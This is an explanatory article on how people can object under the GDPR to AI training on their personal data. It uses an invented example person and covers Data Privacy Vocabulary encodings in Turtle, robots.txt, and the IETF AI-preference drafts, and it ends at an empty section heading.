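# Machine-readable objections to the use of personal data in AI training

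## How personal data reaches a model, and what the right to object requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to object to certain uses of information about them. Training an AI model on web text is often such a use. The text names people, and the companies that collect it rarely have any contact with them. A machine-readable objection is one that a computer can process without a human reading it first. In principle, one such objection could reach every organisation that holds a copy of a person's data. Whether it could in practice depends on where the copies are, who is responsible for each, and what the law requires of an organisation that receives an objection.

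### From a forum thread to a model's weights

In an invented example, a member of a forum for amateur choirs wrote in 2019 that Anna Berg had given up singing because of her epilepsy. Anna did not write the post and does not run the forum. She is the data subject, the GDPR's term for the identifiable person whom personal data is about. The forum's operator is a controller because it decides why and how to publish the thread, and so it owes her the GDPR's duties.

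Some time later a crawler, a program that saves web pages and follows their links to further pages, reaches the thread. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidance on web scraping in July 2026. According to its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a crawler without collection criteria can start from a short list of addresses and end up exploring a large part of the internet, leaving its operator with limited knowledge of the personal data it collects. Suppose the operator trains no models itself and publishes its copy of the web for others to download. It is also a controller, because it chose to make that copy. The draft does not discuss organisations that scrape and merely hold datasets for others, though it does not exempt them from the law. This gap is awkward because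 every later copy of the sentence about Anna comes from the operator's copy.

A second organisation downloads the crawl and turns it into a training corpus, the text from which a model learns. It removes web page code, duplicates and low-quality pages, and stores the rest in a uniform format. It may also filter out personal data with a recognisable pattern, such as telephone and social security numbers. A name and an illness in an ordinary sentence have no such pattern, so the sentence about Anna probably stays in. If the organisation keeps only the text, the web address of the thread may well be lost.

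A third organisation, the developer, trains a model on the corpus. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to improve the predictions. No entry in the weights bears Anna's name, but a model can memorise passages and reproduce them. The developer then releases the weights, and everyone who downloads them gets whatever the model has retained about her. (Whether weights are themselves personal data is contested.)

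The EDPB holds that, in principle, a scraper and a developer that uses its finished dataset are each responsible for their own processing, and the scraper is not responsible for the re-use. By the same reasoning, the corpus builder is a controller for its filtering. If the developer commissions the dataset and gives documented instructions on its sources and categories of data, the developer is generally the controller, and the scraper may be only a processor, an organisation that handles data on another's behalf. If the two set the collection criteria together, they may be jointly responsible. A company that builds the released model into a product has duties of its own, such as monitoring the product's output.

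So Anna may have to deal with a forum, a crawl operator, a corpus builder, a developer and any number of companies that run the model, and she has probably heard only of the forum.

### What Anna can demand

Every controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent is an unlikely basis here because a scraper has no relationship with the people on the pages it copies, and a website's failure to block crawlers does not count as their consent. Private companies therefore often rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). This basis permits processing that is necessary for a legitimate purpose, provided the person's interests do not outweigh the controller's. The EDPB describes a text model whose developer would generally pass this balancing test, but in that example the people concerned, unlike Anna, had manifestly made the content public themselves.

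Anna may also never learn that this has happened. Article 14 requires a controller that did not get someone's data from them directly to inform them, normally within a month, unless doing so is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB applies this exception to a developer that collects posts from social media and discussion forums going back 20 years, without direct identifiers. That developer only has to publish a notice on its website and adopt safeguards, such as excluding pages that directly identify people. The EDPB does not apply the exception to a controller that holds the full names and email addresses of a closed group of 5,000 users. Anna's case falls between these two, because her post contains a full name but no contact details, and the corpus was meant to exclude such pages.

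If nobody tells Anna that they process her data, she can ask under Article 15, the right of access, which requires a controller to confirm whether it does and give her a copy. *CHAPTER III*, the GDPR's chapter on individual rights as published by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), also entitles her to know the recipients of the data, or at least their categories, and any available information about its source. These details are more useful to her than the copy because they help her find out where her data came from and where it went. But an operator that lets anyone download its crawl may have no list of recipients to give her.

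Article 17 gives her a right to erasure on certain grounds. It could apply here if the processing was unlawful, or if she has objected and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some scientific research. Articles 17(2) and 19 also require some controllers to notify others of an erasure.

Article 21(1) gives Anna the right to object at any time to processing that rests on legitimate interests or on a public task. She has to give grounds relating to her "particular situation". Hers are that the data concerns her health, that someone else published it, and that an employer might one day ask a chatbot about her. A controller that doubts these grounds can ask for more detail, but it cannot refuse her objection just because it is short.

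After that the burden of proof is on the controller. It must stop using the data unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests, rights and freedoms, or needs the data for legal claims. The GDPR does not define "compelling", but the grounds must be stronger than the interest that first justified the processing. Otherwise, any controller that had passed the balancing test could defeat every objection. A developer would struggle to show before training that it needs one post about a choir, but it would have a stronger argument afterwards, when complying might mean retraining the model.

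Under the GDPR, a person can object to the use of their data for direct marketing without giving a reason, and the controller cannot refuse. A reform that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would similarly make the right to object to AI training unconditional, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The reform is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

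A controller has one month to tell Anna what it has done about her request, and can take two more if the case is complex or it has many requests. Meanwhile, Article 18 lets her demand that the controller restrict its use of her data while it checks whether its grounds override hers. During the restriction, it may store the data but do almost nothing else with it without her consent. The controller should therefore leave her post out of any training run that starts during the restriction.

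Her illness gives her another argument. Health data belongs to the special categories that Article 9 in principle forbids anyone to process, and legitimate interests alone do not lift the ban. Scrapers collect such data anyway, often unintentionally. The EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A scraper could rely on the same reasoning if its processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways, it collects the sensitive data only incidentally, it cannot readily tell what it has collected, and it takes measures against spreading the data. One such measure is deleting the data from the dataset on request, once the person plausibly indicates that it is sensitive. Anna could do so by pointing to the sentence. The guidelines are still a draft,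 and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026, so this route may change.

### Which Anna Berg?

All these rights depend on the controller being able to find the records in a dataset that belong to the person who objects, a task called matching. The EDPB concedes that both the scraper and a later user of the dataset may be unable to determine whose data is in it, but insists that the controller remains accountable. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) calls the draft unusually candid on this point.

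Under Article 12(6), a controller that has reasonable doubts about the identity of the person writing to it can ask for the additional information it needs to confirm who they are. Article 11, headed *Processing which does not require identification*, covers data that the controller cannot connect to anyone. A developer does not need to know who Anna is to train a model, and Article 11(1) does not require it to collect extra information merely to comply with the GDPR. If it can demonstrate that it is unable to identify her, Article 11(2) suspends Articles 15 to 20, which include access and erasure, until she supplies information that allows the developer to identify her.

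Article 21 is not on that list, but the omission gives Anna's objection only limited protection. Article 12(2) allows a controller in this position to refuse any request under Articles 15 to 22, including an objection, if it can show that it cannot tell which data is hers. In either case, the controller must demonstrate this inability, not just assert it. A commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that controllers misread Article 11 as a reason to reject people's requests, when its purpose is only to spare controllers from gathering more data.

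Whether a developer can find Anna's post depends on the details she sends. Her name alone might match hundreds of Anna Bergs, and a developer that deleted every one of them would remove other people's data without their asking. The thread's address would identify the post if the corpus still records addresses. A quotation from the post would work even if it does not, provided that the filtering left the wording intact. The EDPB suggests something close to this as a voluntary safeguard, an opt-out list on which people can give the details that identify them on particular websites, including before any scraping takes place. The drawback is that Anna has to show companies she has never dealt with where to find a sentence about her epilepsy in order to keep it out of a model.

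### Objections, copyright opt-outs and message formats

Copyright holders have a separate opt-out, which is easy to confuse with Anna's objection. Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets them state that a work may not be used for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Anna cannot make this statement, called a rights reservation, because she does not hold the copyright in the post. Her objection instead protects her as the person the post is about, whoever wrote it. A developer may have to respect both. In the EDPB's example of a lawful text model, the developer excludes works with a reservation and separately helps data subjects to exercise their rights.

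Website operators can also turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. This site-level signal covers whatever is published at an address, whoever it is about. The EDPB wants controllers to skip sites that clearly oppose scraping in this way. If the choir forum had used such a file and the crawler had obeyed it, the thread would have stayed out of the crawl. But Anna could not have set the signal herself, and it would not have covered a copy of the post on another site. She needs a person-level objection, one that covers data about her wherever it is stored. Article 21(5) already allows people to object to online services "by automated means using technical specifications".

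Such specifications come in two kinds, vocabularies and protocols. A vocabulary is a published set of defined terms that lets different computer systems read a statement in the same way. With a shared vocabulary, the developer's software can recognise Anna's message as an objection to AI training under Article 21. A protocol is a set of rules for sending, authenticating, acknowledging and answering a message. It determines where Anna's message goes, how the recipient checks that it comes from her, and what she gets back.

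A rights request needs both a vocabulary and a protocol, because it involves several exchanges between the person and the controller. In *How to Manage My Data?*, Esteves, Pandit and colleagues (2024) describe how the controller confirms receipt, verifies the person's identity, asks for more information if it cannot do so, and then fulfils the request or justifies its refusal. They found no standard for managing this process. The closest was the Data Rights Protocol, which defines the flow of requests and responses but does not cover all the GDPR's rights or use a standard vocabulary. Their proposal builds on the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which supplies terms for requests, refusals and reasons, but they left connecting it to a protocol for later work.

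### Five steps

Anna's objection has to get through five steps before it makes any difference to her.

1. Stating the objection. The message has to express who objects, to which use and on what grounds, in terms that the recipient's software can interpret.
2. Matching it to records. The holder of a dataset has to find the post about this Anna Berg, and leave the others alone.
3. Delivering it to everyone who holds a copy. The forum's operator can delete the thread, and the crawl, the corpus and the developer's copy will all still contain it.
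4. Getting the holder to act. A controller may ignore the message, dispute her grounds, plead that it cannot identify her, or fall outside the reach of European regulators.
5. Changing what the model holds or says. Deleting the post from the corpus helps with the next model and leaves the weights of the present one as they were. The EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. For sensitive data it expects them to use output filters, software that blocks or edits what a model says, and in the longer term to consider machine unlearning, a family of methods that try to make a model behave as if it had never seen the data.

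## Writing an objection in the Data Privacy Vocabulary

A developer's software has to recognise Anna's message as an objection before it can act on it. The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) supplies terms for this. It is a public collection of defined concepts, such as the data subject, the legal basis, the purpose and the rights that apply, for describing how organisations use personal data. Pandit, Esteves and colleagues (2024) present it in *Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV)* as a way to write such descriptions in machine-readable form. Companies mainly use it to document their compliance, but it also contains most of what a person needs to write a request.

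### Who maintains DPV and how its terms work

The Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group (DPVCG) maintains DPV. Its host is the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's technical standards. The group grew out of SPECIAL, a research project the EU funded from 2017 to 2019. Anyone can join, and it works in public on GitHub. Contributors have included academics, company staff and people from the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein.

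DPV is less official than the W3C's name can make it look. DPVCG's *Rights Management* (2026), which covers rights in the current release, carries the same notice as the other DPV documents, that it is "not a W3C Standard" and is not on the track to becoming one. A community group can publish a specification without the reviews that a W3C standard has to pass. Both are voluntary, but a developer deciding whether to build software for incoming objections has less reason to expect that anyone will send them in DPV than in a W3C standard.

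The current release, DPV 2.3, came out in February 2026 and has 9,982 concepts, according to DPVCG's *Changelog for DPV 2.3* (2026). More than half are in the extension for locations. The core vocabulary has 1,175 terms, and other extensions cover particular laws and technologies. The GDPR extension, which Esteves, Koulierakis and colleagues (2026) document in *EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, has a term for each of the data subject's rights, including `eu-gdpr:A21` for the right to object. An AI extension covers models, training data and the stages of development.

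Every term has its own web address, so the same address refers to the same concept in any program that uses it. The terms also form a hierarchy. In DPVCG's collection of examples, one invented television company defines a purpose for improving its service on customers' equipment, and another defines one for improving the signal to their sets. Both place their new term under DPV's existing term for optimisation that benefits consumers. Software that doesn't recognise either purpose can follow the hierarchy upwards to find roughly what it means. Anna can create a missing term in the same way, provided that DPV has a broader one to put it under.

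### The parts of a rights request

In 2024, Esteves and colleagues published their model of a rights request as a specification, *Rights Exercising with DPV*. In the first part of the model, the controller describes each use of personal data as a process, with its purpose, data and legal basis, and attaches the rights that apply. DPV's GDPR extension maps legal bases to rights, so software can determine that the right to object applies to a process based on legitimate interests.

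The vocabulary separates passive rights, which apply automatically, from active rights, such as the right to object, which a person has to exercise. For active rights, the property `isExercisedAt` points to a notice with the address for requests and the information to include. If every organisation that held Anna's data published such a notice, a program could gather the addresses and write to all of them, but it would still need a list of those organisations, which Anna does not have.

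Notices are the second part of the model. Controllers can use them to tell people which rights they have, report progress on a request, or explain why they will not fulfil it. In a `RightNonFulfilmentNotice`, they can also name another organisation that the person should approach, so a corpus builder could use one to refer Anna to the crawl operator. Other notices cover the information that Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require, including the source of data that the controller did not collect from the person directly. The GDPR lets controllers name the recipients of data by category, but DPV has no list of these categories. A crawl operator that does not know who downloaded its files therefore has no standard term for even the kind of organisation that did.

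The third part is a record of what happened. Each event, such as the request, its acknowledgement or the final answer, is a `RightExerciseActivity`, and a `RightExerciseRecord` groups the activities that belong together. Each activity has a date and a status. Two members of the group proposed ten statuses in a message to a W3C mailing list, *Re: Proposal for Exercising Rights*. They separated `RequestAccepted` from `RequestFulfilled`, which would help Anna if a developer agreed to her objection and then did nothing. An auditor could also use these records, instead of emails, to check how a controller handled requests. The model has a property for recording that someone acted on another person's behalf, as a parent does for a child. A privacy organisation could presumably use the same property to object for thousands of people at once.

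The fourth part, justifications, consists of coded reasons. *Justifications Extension* (Esteves, Krog and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by whether they explain why a step is not required, failed, is late or should happen. In a presentation of their model, Esteves and colleagues counted 62 of these terms, compared with eight in the Data Rights Protocol.

The last part turns the request into rules that software can evaluate, written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard for expressing permissions, prohibitions and duties. An ODRL rule specifies who imposes it, whom it binds, what action it concerns, which data or other asset it covers and under what conditions it applies. ODRL has no terms for privacy law, so DPV supplies them. The right of access becomes a duty to provide a copy of the data, and the right to erasure becomes a duty to delete it. The right to object becomes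 a prohibition on using the data where the processing is based on legitimate interests or a public task. A condition can narrow the prohibition to one purpose, such as direct marketing or scientific research. The specification has no example for AI training, but the pattern is easy to extend to it.

### Anna's message

Turtle is a text format for linked data, in which every statement has a subject, a property and a value. The word `a` gives the type of a thing, a semicolon introduces another statement about the same subject, and square brackets enclose an unnamed item. Text after `#` is a comment. A prefix such as `dpv:` stands for the web address of a vocabulary, and a complete file would begin by declaring its prefixes. The prefix `ex:` marks names that exist only in this example.

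An objection to the developer of a model could look like this:

```turtle
# The request
ex:objection a odrl:Request ;                  # ODRL
    dct:issued "2026-11-02"^^xsd:date ;        # Dublin Core
    dpv:hasRight eu-gdpr:A21 ;                 # DPV: right to object
    dpv:hasJustification ex:ground ;           # DPV
    odrl:prohibition [                         # ODRL
        odrl:assigner ex:anna ;
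        odrl:assignee ex:developer ;
        odrl:action ai:ModelTraining ;         # DPV: AI training
        odrl:target ex:post ;
        odrl:constraint [
            odrl:leftOperand dpv:LegalBasis ;  # DPV
            odrl:operator odrl:isA ;
            odrl:rightOperand eu-gdpr:A6-1-f   # DPV: legitimate interests
        ]
    ] .
```

# The parties
ex:anna a dpv:DataSubject ;                    # DPV
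    foaf:name "Anna Berg" .                    # FOAF
ex:developer a dpv:DataController .            # DPV

# The grounds
ex:ground a dpv:Justification ;                # DPV
    skos:broader justifications:Objection ;    # DPV
    skos:prefLabel "Particular situation"@en ; # INVENTED
    dct:description "Someone else posted about my health.
        An employer might ask a chatbot about me."@en .

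# The data
ex:post a dpv:SpecialCategoryPersonalData ;    # DPV
    skos:broader pd:MedicalHealth ;            # DPV: health data
    dpv:hasDataSubject ex:anna ;               # DPV
    dct:isPartOf ex:thread ;                   # the thread's address
    ex:quotation "Anna Berg has given up singing" ;  # INVENTED
    ex:inCorpus ex:someCorpus .                # INVENTED
```

In plain language, Anna Berg objects under Article 21 to the developer's use of a post about her health to train AI models on the basis of legitimate interests. Almost everything comes from published vocabularies. Besides DPV and ODRL, the message uses Dublin Core, a set of general terms for dates, descriptions and the like, and FOAF, a vocabulary for describing people. (SKOS, the source of `skos:broader`, expresses hierarchies of terms.)

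When Esteves and colleagues published their specification, Anna would have had to invent a term for AI training. DPVCG added `ModelTraining` in April 2025, and *AI Technology Concepts* (Golpayegani and Pandit, 2025) defines it as processing data to train an AI model. In release 2.3, the definition refers instead to determining or improving a model's parameters, as a listing of the AI extension in lmodel's *DPV* shows. The term is unrelated to `train-ai`, a preference signal for websites that the Internet Engineering Task Force is drafting. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, now has its own term beneath `ModelTraining`, so Anna's message covers both, at least for software that follows the current hierarchy.

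`ModelTraining` fits the developer better than the other organisations in the chain. A crawl operator that only publishes a copy of the web trains no models, and neither does a corpus builder that only cleans text, so a prohibition on `ModelTraining` would require nothing of them. Release 2.3 has a separate term, `DataOperation`, for processing data to develop or use AI models, and its narrower terms include data collection and data cleaning. Anna should use `DataOperation` when she writes to the crawl operator or the corpus builder. The law does not require her to be so exact, but software would act on the terms she chose.

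The first invented item is a term for Anna's grounds. Four terms in the Justifications Extension cover objections that something is inaccurate, lacks a legal basis, is unnecessary or is unlawful. None of them matches the "particular situation" of Article 21, under which a person can object even to lawful processing of accurate data. The example therefore places the new term under the general one for objections. A program that does not recognise the new term can still identify the message as an objection, though someone has to read the description to judge how strong the grounds are. If the Commission's proposal for an unconditional right to object to AI training became law, Anna could leave out her grounds.

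The invented pointers to the data cause more trouble. DPV's terms for training, validation and testing data describe the data's role, not where a passage is in a corpus. If the corpus has not kept the thread's address, Anna depends on `ex:quotation` and `ex:inCorpus`, and the developer's software can't be expected to interpret `ex:quotation` as "search for these words". DPV has no broader property from which the software could infer this.

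Quoting the post also creates another copy of what it contains. The example therefore stops before the word "epilepsy", but a shorter quotation is more likely to match the wrong text, and the objection still labels the post as concerning her health. She could instead send a fingerprint of the sentence, a short code that a program calculates from the text, and the developer could compare it with fingerprints of its own sentences. But changing one comma completely changes an ordinary fingerprint, and corpus builders routinely alter punctuation and spacing, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how to prepare the text.

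### What the developer sends back

If the developer acknowledges the message two days later and then asks Anna to prove who she is, its record might look like the one below. Every property and status in it comes from DPV or Dublin Core.

```turtle
ex:record a dpv:RightExerciseRecord ;
    dct:hasPart ex:step1, ex:step2, ex:step3 .

ex:step1 a dpv:RightExerciseActivity ;
    dct:date "2026-11-02"^^xsd:date ;
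    dpv:hasStatus dpv:RequestInitiated .

ex:step2 a dpv:RightExerciseActivity ;
    dct:date "2026-11-04"^^xsd:date ;
    dpv:hasStatus dpv:RequestAcknowledged .

ex:step3 a dpv:RightExerciseActivity ;
    dct:date "2026-11-16"^^xsd:date ;
    dpv:hasStatus dpv:RequestRequiresAction ;
    dpv:hasJustification eu-gdpr:JustificationA12IdentityRequired ;
    dpv:hasNotice ex:demand .

ex:demand a dpv:RightNonFulfilmentNotice ;
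    dpv:hasRecipient ex:anna ;
    dpv:hasProcess [
        a dpv:Process ;
        dpv:isImplementedByEntity ex:anna ;    # Anna has to act
        dpv:hasPersonalData pd:OfficialID ;    # by sending an ID
        dpv:hasObligation [
            a dpv:Obligation ;
            dpv:hasConsequenceOfFailure dpv:RequestRejected ;
            dpv:hasDuration "P14D"^^xsd:duration   # within 14 days
        ]
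    ] .
```

The demand follows one of DPVCG's examples, in which a controller asks for an official ID before it fulfils a request for data portability, the right to take one's data elsewhere. An ID makes sense there because the controller usually has an account to compare it with. The developer of a language model has no account for Anna. Her identity card would prove that the sender is called Anna Berg, but not that the post is about her rather than another Anna Berg. Asking for the thread's address would be more useful. The developer could give `JustificationA12InformationRequired` as its reason, a term the GDPR extension provides for requests that need further information.

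Two developers could also encode the same demand for ID in different ways. The Justifications Extension has one term for identity verification that is still required, listed as a reason for delay, and another for verification that has failed, listed as a reason for non-fulfilment. DPVCG's example uses the second, although the person can still send her ID. The type of notice could vary too. The definitions give a notice that asks for more information as an example of a `RightFulfilmentNotice`, yet the example with the ID is a `RightNonFulfilmentNotice`. A person would understand either notice, but a regulator's program that counts refusals across a thousand developers would get a total that depends partly on which terms each developer chose.

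Once Anna has answered, the developer decides whether to agree. If it does, it sets the status to `RequestAccepted` and later to `RequestFulfilled`. The second status alone does not show what the developer did. It might have deleted the post from its corpus, left it out of the next training run or added an output filter to the existing model, and these would affect Anna to very different degrees. The developer could describe its action in a further process, but the model of Esteves and colleagues does not require it to.

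If the developer refuses, it sets the status to `RequestRejected` and gives a justification. The most obvious one is `LegitimateInterestOverride`, for cases where the controller's legitimate interest overrides the person's interests or rights. Because Article 21 also requires the grounds to be compelling, a developer could choose this term honestly and still break the law. The Justifications Extension has terms for disproportionate effort and for requests that are impossible to fulfil, but Article 21 recognises neither as a defence in itself. The GDPR extension has versions of both for Article 14, which covers the duty to inform people.

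A coded reply is easier to check against the law than a letter, because the developer has to state each defence separately instead of running several together. Anna's software could flag a refusal on grounds of disproportionate effort as soon as it arrived and draft a complaint to the regulator.

That software would have to contain the legal rules itself, because a message can be correct DPV and still describe something unlawful. One of DPVCG's examples is a notice that delays a rights request by six months because of the number of requests. The example names no law, but under the GDPR a controller has at most three months to respond.

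### Matching, authentication and enforcement

Anna's message gives a developer several clues for finding the post, but DPV has no method for the search, so the developer has to work one out. Nothing in the file proves who wrote it, either. Anyone can type `foaf:name "Anna Berg"`, including someone who wants to find out whether a corpus contains a post about her health. DPV can express that a controller requires identity verification, but the verification has to happen outside DPV. Esteves and colleagues hope to connect their model to European Digital Identity wallets, apps that let people in the EU prove who they are. A wallet would show that the sender's name is Anna Berg, but other people have that name too.

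Getting an objection to further recipients is partly a legal problem. For rectification, erasure and restriction, *Rights Exercising with DPV* adds the controller's duties under Article 19 concerning organisations that received the data. It adds none for an objection, because Article 19 does not mention objections. The GDPR extension's notice about recipients also covers only those three rights. Anna would do better to combine her objection with a request for erasure, since a successful objection is one of the grounds for erasure. The specification allows several rules in one policy, so a single file could contain both. The crawl operator would then have to tell any recipients it knew of about the erasure, unless that proved impossible or took disproportionate effort.

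Writing the objection as an ODRL policy also allows software called an evaluator to determine whether the policy is active, fulfilled or violated. A developer could run an evaluator over its training pipeline and block any run that included Anna's post. The tools for this are immature. According to *Interoperable Interpretation and Evaluation of ODRL Policies*, the lack of a formal account of enforcement hinders ODRL's adoption, and the paper proposes a standard compliance report as part of the remedy. DPVCG has also not finished the profile that will specify where each DPV term belongs in a policy, according to its *Guide for using DPV with ODRL*. Even a finished evaluator would have to rely on the developer for the facts about a training run.

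No law obliges a developer to run such software or to accept DPV. Article 21(5) of the GDPR, which covers objecting by automated means, does not specify a format. The GDPR does not require a particular form for an ordinary objection either, so an email in plain English has the same legal force as the file.

### Protocols that could carry the message

Esteves and colleagues plan to address some of this by integrating their model with either the Data Rights Protocol, to which DPV could add the missing GDPR terms, or Advanced Data Protection Control (ADPC).

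The Austrian privacy organisation noyb and researchers at the Vienna University of Economics and Business published ADPC in 2021 as an alternative to cookie banners. A website sends the browser a list of the consents it wants, and the browser returns the user's decisions. The user can also withdraw consent or object through the browser, so ADPC is the kind of technical specification that Article 21(5) refers to. By attaching a DPV policy to an objection, the browser could state exactly which use of the data the person objects to.

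Anna's browser communicates only with websites she visits. It could deliver her objection to the choir forum, but the crawl operator, the corpus builder and the developer get the forum's pages through a crawler and have no contact with her browser. She could visit each company's website just to send the signal, but she would have to know which companies to visit, and filling in a form there would take little longer.

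IEEE 7012, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, has a similar limit. Known as P7012 while it was a draft, it covers machine-readable privacy terms that a person proposes to an online service in place of the service's own. *Extension for IEEE P7012 (P7012)*, by Esteves, Pandit and Henderson, supplies DPV concepts for the standard and is still a draft. The standard assumes two parties that deal with each other and can reach an agreement. It could help Anna if she were a member of the forum and wanted its operator to keep her own posts away from AI developers. But the post about her epilepsy is someone else's, and the developer is not asking her to agree to anything.

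### Use so far

Organisations use DPV in compliance software and consent management platforms, and to document impact assessments and records of processing, according to a directory of vocabularies kept by Dublin Core's maintainers. In these tasks an organisation describes its own conduct, so it can benefit from a common format even if nobody outside reads the result. A format for objections, however, is useful only once people send objections and controllers read them.

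No developer, corpus builder or crawl operator is known to accept objections to AI training in DPV. There also seems to be no published trial that measured how many such requests a controller's software interpreted correctly or how much time they saved. The evidence for the rights model is a review by legal experts within the DPV community, which Esteves and colleagues report in their presentation. The review is a reasonable check on whether the terms reflect the GDPR, but it does not show whether two organisations that had never communicated would encode a request in the same way.

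DPVCG is turning the 2024 specification into official guidance, but its *Guide for using DPV for Rights Exercise and Management* is still a work in progress. The guide covers records and communications but, for now, leaves out tools, software libraries and interfaces. Anna could write her objection in Turtle today and attach it to an email, but the employee who opened the email would read the covering text and probably ignore the attachment.

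## The IETF preference signal and the October 2026 robots.txt proposal

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a shared instruction against AI training in robots.txt, and an engineer at Anthropic said his company had begun work on it. The instruction is much simpler than Anna's DPV file, but like any site-level signal, it has to come from a website's operator, so Anna could use it only through the choir forum. The instruction builds on unfinished work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

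### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994, and the IETF published a formal specification, RFC 9309, in 2022. An operator places the file at the top level of a website. The choir forum's file might contain two groups of rules:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The `User-Agent` line names the crawler a group of rules applies to, and an asterisk covers every crawler not named in another group. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, should therefore fetch nothing, while other crawlers should skip only the members' pages. If two rules match the same address, the crawler follows the one with the longer path. These rules are requests, and the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores them or gives a false name.

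The robots.txt format suits AI training badly. An operator has to know the name of every company's crawler and add each new one. The rules also control only whether a crawler fetches a page, so an operator cannot use them to allow search but refuse training when the same crawler collects pages for both. Google responded with Google-Extended, a name that operators can list in robots.txt although no crawler uses it. Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the page, and the rule for Google-Extended determines whether Google may then use it for Gemini, its family of AI models.

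### The vocabulary draft

The IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group has worked on a common alternative for almost two years. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), Alissa Cooper, director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which works on technology policy, traces the group partly to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. She writes that the drafting created a need for signals that developers could commit to follow.

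The group decided to describe what people do with content, because a preference about AI as a tool would make little sense. Search engines use AI at many stages, however they present the results, as the IETF has explained on its blog. The current vocabulary, set out in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, September 2026), has three categories of use. Each applies to an "asset", meaning a digital file or stream of data.

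The definition of AI Training is "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". It excludes training a model exclusively for other tasks, such as classification, even if the model could generate text. In December 2025, Keller and Thomson had a category for training or fine-tuning "foundation models". In the August 2026 version, they replaced it with the training of any model used to generate synthetic content.

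AI Use, added in September, covers giving a generative model an asset as input when the user did not supply it directly, such as when a chatbot looks up a web page to answer a question. Search covers applications that mainly select assets and send users to them, and does not include AI summaries. It overrides the other two categories, so an operator who allows Search also allows the training of models that serve only the search application.

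For each category, a statement either allows the use or disallows it. The recipient ends up with one of three values, "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown", and "unknown" applies wherever the statement is silent. Keller and Thomson take no position on how a developer should treat it. The suggested syntax is short:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

This disallows training, allows search and leaves AI Use unknown. Adding quotation marks, as in `train-ai="n"`, makes the value unrecognised, so the preference becomes unknown. A single capital letter in a label, as in `Train-AI=n`, invalidates the whole statement, including the correct parts.

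An asset can have several statements, from different people or through different channels. If any of them disallows a use, the result is "disallowed" even if the others allow it, unless the recipient has another way to resolve the conflict. A contract that permits the use would normally prevail over the signal.

Compliance with the vocabulary is voluntary, and its definitions are provisional. The working group had planned to submit the document for approval in August 2026, but the September version still carries a warning that it does not reflect consensus.

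### Attaching a preference to a page

The working group's second draft, by Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, specifies how a preference reaches a crawler. An operator can add a `Content-Usage` line to robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /members/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /concerts/ train-ai=y
```

Crawlers may fetch everything except the members' pages, and developers may train only on the concert announcements. The rules for fetching and for use work separately. The members' pages have no stated usage preference, because usage preferences apply only to pages that a crawler may fetch. The two sets of rules also resolve conflicts differently. If an `Allow` and a `Disallow` rule have the same path, the crawler may fetch the page, but if two usage preferences conflict, the restrictive one applies.

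The server can also send the preference with the page itself, in the HTTP header, the block of technical information that comes before the content:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Two practical problems make the robots.txt version slow to take effect. Existing software must be updated to handle the new line; Google's parser, for example, discards lines it does not recognise. A crawler that has its own group of rules also ignores the general group, so an operator with separate rules for thirty crawlers would have to repeat the preference thirty times.

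### The Kelley draft

Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, avoids both problems. Kevin Kelley, the Anthropic engineer, keeps the existing grammar of robots.txt and puts a purpose where the name of a crawler would normally be:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /concerts/
```

Any robots.txt parser can read this group, which refuses training on the whole site but allows it for the concert pages. `Disallow` here prohibits training on a page rather than fetching it, so a crawler that respects the group can still download the page. Kelley takes the definition of training from the working group's vocabulary and calls the name in the first line a policy token. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, explains the double underscore as a precaution against parsers that match names loosely and might mistake the token for a crawler.

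The four companies have different timetables. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027 and that Google intends to support it in early 2027. Kelley told the working group's mailing list that Anthropic had started implementing it, but gave no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and says the company's existing crawler controls will remain in place. OpenAI has not explained which rule prevails if an operator allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token.

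Kelley's proposal has no formal standing within the IETF. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and Cooper says more than 1,000 are submitted each year. The working group has adopted the vocabulary and attachment drafts, meaning its participants roughly agreed to pursue them. It may adopt Kelley's as well, fold it into the attachment draft or do neither. Cooper thinks the group's decision may hardly matter, because the token could become the standard in practice if the largest search and AI companies read it and operators add it to their robots.txt files.

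### Criticisms from publishers and developers

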